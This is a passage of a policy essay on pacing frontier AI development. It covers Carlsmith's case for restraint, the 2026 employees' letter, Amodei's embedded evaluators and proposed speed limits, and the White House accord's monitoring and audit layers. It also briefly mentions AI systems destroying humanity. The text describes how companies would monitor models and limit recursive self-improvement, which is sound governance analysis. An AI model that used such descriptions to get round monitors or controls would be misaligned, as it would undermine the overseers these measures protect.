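In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects on moral grounds that Bostrom's paper counts only people who already exist, though Bostrom's earlier work helped to persuade many readers that future generations matter enormously. Most people also care about what happens after their own deaths, and Häggström says they would not accept a 95 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse, or even a 1 per cent risk, for a chance to live to 1,000.

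He thinks the failure to discuss consent is even worse. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has a procedure for getting that agreement. Still, his demand exposes a weakness in the surgery comparison, because an AI company would impose risks on everyone, including people who, unlike a surgical patient, never chose them.

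Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom said something similar when he answered a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not call the paper's stance correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. Accelerationists therefore misuse the 97 per cent figure when they quote it as his advice.

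Barnett defends a focus on the near term by arguing that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Human extinction would then kill eight billion people without ending intelligent life. This makes the loss smaller only for someone who values the machines' future as a substitute for ours.

Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight but still takes the harm of delay seriously. He puts the continuing risk to civilisation from nuclear war and engineered diseases at about 0.1 per cent a year. Counting ordinary deaths as well, he estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could achieve reductions of this size each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore disagrees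 with people who would hold AI back over a risk of 1 per cent or less, or until somebody proved it safe.

### What restraint buys and costs

Carlsmith's March 2026 essay on restraint starts from the fact that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. He wants governments and companies to be able to slow down when they see the need, which he calls "building the brakes". A single company can use its lead over rivals to work on safety, or drop out of the race, but the others will carry on. The rest of his analysis is mostly about restraint that binds several companies or countries at once.

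He argues that competitors don't always have to race. Suppose a country thinks that rushing to build superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction if it gets there first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the eventual risk is only 10 per cent when neither rushes, a country that rushes alone adds 40 percentage points to its own risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning.

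Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, so each will cooperate if he expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by defecting whatever the others do. A stag hunt is easier to solve, but it makes pessimism self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too. Carlsmith adds that the comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

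Domestic regulation seems more manageable to him. Aviation regulators approve aircraft without building them, and a similar body could review AI companies' evidence of safety while the companies kept competing. He finds it strange that firms whose product might kill everyone need far less approval than an airline or a nuclear plant.

Rival states cannot easily find a neutral regulator. Inspectors would have to see how a new American model works before approving it, and the United States would assume that any Chinese inspector would pass the secrets on. The countries could share everything, merge their projects or let one dominant power enforce the rules. The last two options would concentrate control over AI, which is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint. He concedes that an unrestrained race may also concentrate power.

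Democracies could also lose their lead through restraint, either by regulating while authoritarian states do not or by giving away their methods while cooperating. Better algorithms make this harder to prevent. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He therefore thinks an agreement that relied on chip controls could hold for a few years but perhaps not for decades.

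He also warns briefly that progress built up during a pause could overwhelm a society when the pause ends, and that clumsy restrictions could provoke a backlash or divide people politically without making anyone safer. Such division is easy to imagine in the United States, where Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast.

To address most of these costs, Carlsmith would replace a single long pause with rules that apply again at each new level of capability and include tests that a developer could realistically pass. This is close to pacing, and the company he works for now favours it too. He writes that he speaks only for himself.

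### From a letter to a law

Pacing entered public debate in the United States on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

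Amodei went further in September, after deciding that AI had become too fast and too poorly controlled. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
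3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step needs government support because competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, would make some forms of coordination difficult.

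In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to stop AI from taking over all the work of building its successors. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

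A speed limit on AI development requires a way to measure speed, and every candidate has a flaw. Legislators could limit the share of research that AI leads, but Anthropic's estimate of 26 per cent relies on ratings by its own models. They could limit how quickly capabilities improve, but METR's figures for Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, so a company accused of exceeding a limit of 1.5 could plausibly deny it. Inspectors can count chips more reliably, but better methods let a company advance without buying more. Embedded evaluators would help with all three measures, which may be why Amodei starts with them.

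A limit on recursive self-improvement could also make the race less intense. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If self-improvement takes off, the first laboratory to achieve it could gain a lead equivalent to many years. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, since the danger will be easier to see as systems approach it. He expects an immediate deal on self-improvement to be harder to reach.

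The White House acted between Amodei's two essays. On 29 September President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

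- Each company monitors its models during training and use, watching for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and for attempts to hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

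None of these four layers limits how fast a company may advance. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

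Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The third layer brings in outsiders, but an auditor who visits to check a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. Unlike most existing AI regulation, the accord covers training as well as released models.

The most ambitious of these proposals is the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A", which calls for joint American and Chinese control of chips and AI capabilities. It is the only one that describes in any detail how two rivals could check each other. Neither government has adopted it.

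| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Develop the tools to pace AI later | A request to the US government |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Put outside evaluators inside companies | Voluntary at Anthropic, proposed for others |
| Coordination among companies, then with China, September 2026 | Limit the rate of progress | Proposed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Require controls and audits, with no limit on pace | Voluntary for six companies |
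| Five principles, November 2026 | Put audits and speed limits into law | Proposed, with some voluntary steps by Anthropic |
| Plan A, 2026 | Control chips and capabilities jointly with China | Proposed |

No entry in the table is legally binding. Some American laws do bind AI companies. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

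### Opponents of pacing

The Trump administration rejects the idea that government should slow AI down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms of the White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the meeting, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

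The administration is even less willing to accept international limits. Common Dreams quotes White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios saying "we totally reject global governance of AI". Days after the accord, Trump also dismissed calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His position is less absolute in practice, since Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development.

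Effective accelerationists object on principle. Andreessen argues that slowing AI down causes deaths. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, although his company SpaceX made a similar moral case for speed to investors. These positions are consistent because the accord commits him to monitoring his models but lets him decide how fast to develop them.

Critics in China have called pacing a Cold War tactic, and Amodei's terms lend the charge some support. He wants the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which deny Chinese companies the best chips, and he writes that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. The Chinese government may see this as a request to stay behind. Amodei wants to keep the controls because China would be more likely to catch up during a slowdown if it could buy the chips. But a country that expects to remain second has less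 to gain from an agreement, so a workable deal would probably have to offer China something in return.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects to companies setting their own pace. A leading company benefits from a slowdown that preserves its lead, and it may define a safe speed as the one it already prefers. Companies can also abandon voluntary limits when investors complain or a rival catches up. Amodei accepts part of this, since he wants a law that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors. Even so, the companies have most of the information legislators would need to write such a law.

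The think tank IFP suggests a milder policy, in which Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Congress would also give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. These measures would let officials find out how fast AI is advancing without relying on the companies' word. Officials would need this information before they could enforce a speed limit, though the measures themselves would not slow AI directly.

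### Would pacing prevent a backlash?

Pacing could make a backlash less likely by reducing two of its causes. Companies with more time would probably have fewer accidents, and slower progress might spread job losses over more years, so more people could retrain or retire. Pacing would also give the 64 per cent of Americans who think AI is developing too fast the slower development they say they want.

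Concern about AI did not track the pace of progress between 2023 and 2026, so it may not fall if progress slows. A person who has lost a job to an existing model is not helped by a delay in the next one. Limits that companies negotiate among themselves could even increase distrust, especially if prices rose or the same few firms kept their lead.

The case for pacing may also encourage opposition that its supporters do not want. When a chief executive says that his industry must slow down, people who want it to stop can reasonably cite him in support. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November quoted company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

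Whether pacing is an early form of backlash depends on who is asking for it. Most of the people who signed the July letter build AI for a living and want to continue. Their letter is organised and motivated by fear of what AI might do, but calling it opposition to AI would be an exaggeration. If Congress limited the pace of AI development because angry voters demanded it, the same rule would be the product of a backlash. It might still be a good rule, and that would be a problem for premise 3, because a backlash would have helped prevent the outcome it is supposed to cause.

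The strongest reason to develop pacing early is that a harsher backlash may come anyway. In Barak's scenario, a panicked ban on new models drives the most capable systems out of public view. If a government already had evaluators inside the companies and the legal power to lower a speed limit on development, it could respond to a terrorist attack by slowing the dangerous work and keeping it under inspection.
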